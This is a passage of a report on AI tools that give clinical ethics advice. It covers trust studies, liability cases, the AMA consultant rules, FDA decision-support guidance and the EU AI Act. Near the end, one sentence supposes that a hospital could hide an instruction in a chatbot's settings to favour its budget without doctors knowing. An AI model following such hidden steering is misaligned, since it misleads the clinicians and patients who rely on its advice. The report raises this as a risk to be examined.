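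A small German study suggests that the link between explainability and trust may be weaker than clinicians think. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave 68 clinicians one of three stories about AI advice, involving intensive care, emergency triage, or a cancer patient deciding on treatment with her doctor. Clinicians rated the AI as less explainable in the triage story than in the other two, but their ratings of its trustworthiness did not differ significantly. With only about 23 people per story, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the stories differed in many ways besides explainability.

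Even if readable weights increased trust, patients would benefit only if clinicians trusted the right advice. The best evidence on this comes from a study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with advice from this system.

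Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation, so they were evidently good at spotting bad advice. Physicians who got less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, so giving doctors more room to reason for themselves did not improve their decisions in this case. The comparison with always following the recommendation does not show that the advice helped, because the physicians might have done just as well without it.

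It is unclear whether doctors would be as good at rejecting bad moral advice. Critical care physicians treat sepsis routinely and can compare a recommendation with the patient's blood pressure. They have less practice with ethical theory, and contested cases have no best answer to compare the advice with. But they know the rule about competent refusals well and would probably notice advice that broke it. The participants in the trolley experiments, who readily followed contradictory advice, had no such training.

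Researchers could test this with settled cases. One group of doctors would see METHAD's number with its inputs and weights, another a paragraph from a language model, and a third both. In some cases the advice would contain a planted mistake, such as overlooking the note in which the woman with the ulcer changes her mind about blood. Suppose that doctors who see only the paragraph follow the bad advice 40% of the time, and that showing the inputs cuts this to 25%. If each doctor judged one such case, a study would need about 150 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 450 is not many more than the 400 who answered the German survey.

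## Laws and professional rules on who answers for the advice

Human ethics consultants advise the people who make the decision. The American Medical Association (AMA) asks physicians who do this work to act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers" (*Ethics Consultations*, Opinion 10.7.1 of its code of ethics). Nobody has to accept their recommendation, but physicians who reject it should explain why.

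Consultants need suitable training and experience, and they should follow their hospital's policies on accountability and on recording the consultation in the patient's chart. If the patient or family did not ask for the consultation, the consultant should tell the patient and seek her agreement to take part. In a 1997 report behind the opinion, an AMA council added that consultants should temper their recommendations when the patient or family has not taken part in the discussion. It also said that consultation services should serve patients and staff, not the interests of the institution.

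The AMA addresses its code to physicians, but many American consultants are social workers, chaplains or administrators. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities has a broader list of core competencies, including analyzing ethical questions, running meetings and knowing health law. Since 2018 it has also offered a certificate to people who have enough experience and pass an exam, but hospitals can use consultants who don't have it.

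Courts have rarely held ethics consultants liable. In 1995, a Boston jury cleared Massachusetts General Hospital and two doctors after staff withheld resuscitation from a comatose woman against her daughter's wishes. One of the doctors chaired the committee that had advised on the case. A plaintiff will usually have a stronger claim against the doctor who acted than against the person who advised. In practice, consultants answer mainly to their colleagues, who know who gave the advice and can ask for the reasons.

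### Who could answer for software

Suppose a hospital uses the toy tool from the start of this report, with a weight of −2 on refusal instead of −5. The tool returns 0.62 for the woman with the bleeding ulcer, and her doctor transfuses her against her will. She survives and files a complaint.

The doctor would probably have to answer first for acting on a tool's advice. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario appeal court upheld an award of $20,000 against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness carrying a card that refused it, even though the transfusion may well have saved her life. A tool's score would be a poor defence in such a case, because doctors are supposed to know the rule that competent patients may refuse treatment.

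The hospital could be responsible as the doctor's employer, and for buying a tool without checking how it handled refusals. The supplier's liability would depend on its contract and on product liability law. In the European Union, a new directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people mainly for injury and damage. A woman whose life the transfusion saved might have no injury that it covers, unless the experience had damaged her mental health.

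The remaining candidate to answer for the advice is whoever set the weights. If the hospital's ethics committee chose the weight of −2, its members are easy to identify. Nobody chose METHAD's 54 weights this way, because a search algorithm fitted them to other people's verdicts. The people who influence a language model include the writers of a vast body of text and everyone who rated its answers in training, so the only realistic candidate is the company that released it.

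In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (2025), Byrnes and Robinson ask whether clinicians, developers or administrators should answer for the advice. They think it depends partly on who had the authority to prevent the outcome. By that test, a hospital that orders staff to follow a tool, rather than letting them ignore it, takes on some of the responsibility they would otherwise bear.

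### What an inquiry would find

Suppose instead that the doctor had followed a language model's advice to transfuse. The table compares what investigators could establish in each case.

| Question | Explicit tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What did the doctor enter? | Three numbers | A description of the case, if someone saved it |
| What produced the advice? | The weight of −2 on refusal (with −5, the output is 0.08) | Unclear, though investigators can change facts and ask again |
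| Would the same entry produce the same advice? | Always | Perhaps not |
| Can investigators test it two years later? | Yes, if the hospital kept the weights | Only if that version still exists |
| Who could have prevented the harm? | The doctor, the hospital and whoever approved the weight | The doctor, the hospital and the developer |

The explicit tool leaves much better evidence about what caused bad advice. With a language model, investigators would have to run the case many times and might still never see the bad advice. If the model gives it one time in ten, 20 runs would fail to reproduce it about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

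The saved conversation with the language model could reveal more about the doctor's part in the decision than the explicit tool's record. The doctor might have written that the patient was frightened and that the patient's sister thought she would accept blood if it became necessary. Investigators could see how the doctor had presented the case and whether she had pushed the model towards transfusion. The explicit tool might record the same doubts only as a 0 where there should have been a 1.

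A file of weights does not show who changed a weight from −5 to −2, or why, unless the hospital keeps a history of changes. If a doctor used a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital may have no record of the conversation.

### The American test: can the doctor check the basis?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions and meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must give recommendations to health professionals about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

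FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January that is not legally binding, explains how the agency reads these conditions. For the independent review, it recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs and of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used. The software should also show the doctor if information about the patient is missing.

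The FDA gives the example of software that was trained on 100,000 cases and lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It does not qualify for the exemption, because doctors cannot tell exactly what information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the result. METHAD would do well on showing its inputs and their influence but badly on the independence of its test data, because its developers have not explained whether the training cases included copies of the test cases.

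A language model is harder to classify. It could quote the nurse's note and the hospital policy that support its recommendation, and a doctor could check both to judge whether the advice was justified, even if something else in the notes had produced it. The FDA does not discuss whether such a justification counts as the "basis" when something else may have produced the recommendation.

The FDA also does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, because users have too little time to review the advice and tend to over-rely on it. A tool meant for cases like the bleeding ulcer would probably not qualify, while one meant for week-long discussions about a ventilator might. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

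The FDA also prefers software that offers options. It says it will not enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. In a real moral dilemma, more than one option is usually defensible. The FDA might therefore be more likely to enforce those rules against a tool that gave one verdict than against one that listed the acceptable choices, as American ethics services do in about half of their cases.

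All of this assumes that the FDA has authority over moral advice, which its guidance never mentions. A supplier could argue that its tool answers a moral question and does not treat a disease. The agency could reply that "transfuse" is a recommendation about treatment, whatever the reasons for it. A supplier cannot be sure which view will prevail until the FDA or a court decides.

Device law classifies software largely by what its maker intends it to do, so a chatbot sold for general use does not become a medical device when a doctor describes a case to it. The exemption covers only advice to professionals. A company that offered patients' families a moral adviser on treatment could not use it, however clearly the software showed the reasons for its advice.

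These rules may change. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Katten, describes a proposal to match scrutiny to a device's clinical importance and autonomy. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, an approach loosely modelled on physicians' training. On its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper proposes no policy change and does not settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

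### European rules and their dates

The European Union has two sets of rules that could apply. Its medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that the maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an outside body, and it belongs in the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death. A tool that might recommend withholding blood seems to belong in that class. But the regulation does not address moral advice, so a supplier could again argue that its tool has no medical purpose.

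The AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists its use, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment. Annex III lists emergency triage but not moral advice at the bedside, so a program that ranked emergency patients for the last ventilator might be covered even if METHAD were not.

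The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes substantially. The law firm Cobalt points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the regulation does not define a substantial change.

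The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight among the Act's duties, and these would help an inquiry. A hospital that gives a general chatbot a new, high-risk purpose can also take on a provider's legal duties under the Act, in which case it could not simply blame the company that trained the model.

According to its preamble, the Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules defined by people. An explicit tool whose weights a committee chose would therefore probably fall outside the Act, while METHAD, whose weights an algorithm learned, would probably count as AI. This could be true even if both used the same formula and weights, and so gave the same advice for every patient. The device regulation does not distinguish between chosen and learned weights.

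Medical devices may soon leave much of the AI Act's system. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). In September 2026, the association of German testing companies objected in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that medical devices could drop out of the Act altogether. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing. The reform is not law as of 5 December, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on it in December.

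### Advice that staff may ignore

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by declaring that a tool only advises and that the doctor remains responsible. Byrnes and Robinson argue that this creates a dilemma. If staff may ignore the tool, they will follow it only when they already agree with it, so consulting it wastes time. If they must follow it, nothing will stop its mistakes from reaching patients. The hospital could employ an ethicist to check each recommendation, but it would then have little need for the tool.

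The first half of this dilemma is too strong. Suppose a doctor is evenly torn between two options and thinks the tool is right in 75% of cases like hers. Its verdict should raise her confidence in the option it recommends from 50% to 75%, even without an explanation. If she had been 90% sure that the tool's answer was wrong, its verdict should lower her confidence only to 75%, and she should still reject the advice. People can therefore learn from advice they are free to ignore. In the trolley experiments, participants also changed their minds because of advice that did not deserve this trust.

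The calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent of the doctor's, but Byrnes and Robinson give a good reason to doubt this. The tool depends on what the doctor enters, so if she has misunderstood the patient's wishes, it will repeat her mistake and seem to confirm it.

They also answer the objection that doctors may ignore human consultants too. Consultants give reasons, which puts pressure on a doctor to reply, and can then respond to her objections. They can also find out things about the case that nobody would have typed into a form. The contrast is convincing for METHAD but weaker for a language model, which can respond to objections and take in any detail the doctor mentions. Byrnes and Robinson discuss chatbots mainly as a way to explain another program's verdict. They object that the explanation would be a rationalisation, like that of an obstetrician who recommends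 a caesarean so that he can play golf and then looks up respectable medical reasons for it.

Byrnes and Robinson use an example from practice to show what a good explanation adds. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth began refusing his medication, and the nurses were distressed both by his refusal and by the thought of forcing him. The ethicist explained that it can be right to force a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient, but this patient would have needed force twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could only work in the long run if he cooperated. A program might also have recommended respecting his refusal, but the nurses could have told his family only that autonomy had outweighed benefit, which Byrnes and Robinson compare to saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

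Formally, an advisory tool doesn't change who is responsible, but it may make disagreeing with it riskier for doctors. If a hospital extended the AMA's rule about explaining departures from advice to cover software, a doctor who disagreed with the tool would have to write a justification, while one who agreed could just click "accept". After a bad outcome, a doctor who had overruled the tool would also look worse than one who had followed it. A better rule would have doctors record their own reasons in either case.

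Academics have paid little attention to these issues. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* covers 44 papers, of which 20 are commentaries and only one is based on empirical research. Benzinger and colleagues found that arguments about autonomy dominated, largely because many papers concerned software that predicts what an incapacitated patient would want. Few papers discussed transparency, and the reviewers cite only one on the lack of accountability. The reviewers found almost nothing on how people and software would work together.

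The review covers papers found in a search in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so it is no guide to current arguments about chatbots. Two of the concerns it records still apply to both kinds of tool. Staff who hand over difficult cases may not develop the moral sensitivity that comes from working through them, and would then be worse at spotting bad advice. Hospitals might also adjust a tool to favour their budgets. Doctors could see a biased weight in an explicit tool, but an instruction hidden in a chatbot's settings could have the same effect without their knowing.

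### Whether published weights make anyone accountable

Publishing a tool's weights does not oblige anyone to answer for them. If METHAD's developers posted all 54 online, a patient could work out why the tool had recommended treating her, but nobody would have to respond to her questions about it.

The lung score's numbers are published, and a named network working under a federal agency had the duty and the power to correct the points for blood type O. This accountability was limited, because the correction did not help patients who had already missed a transplant.

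The lung score also weakens Byrnes and Robinson's claim that even fully visible weights cannot explain why one consideration outweighs another. The claim is true of weights that an algorithm learned from examples, but people who choose weights can explain them, as the lung committee did when it cut the points for past donors.

A human consultant can be held accountable without published weights, because her name is in the chart, she can explain her advice at a meeting, and her employer can dismiss her. A hospital could do something similar for a language model by naming a person who approves its use, reviews its advice and answers complaints. That person would have a harder job than the owner of an explicit tool, because she would answer for advice whose causes she could not fully establish.

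Published weights can protect people from blame. A doctor who transfuses the woman with the ulcer might say she followed the hospital's formula, and the committee might reply that the formula was only advice. To prevent this, the hospital would have to decide in advance who answers for the weights and who answers for applying them to a patient. It could print both names next to the score.
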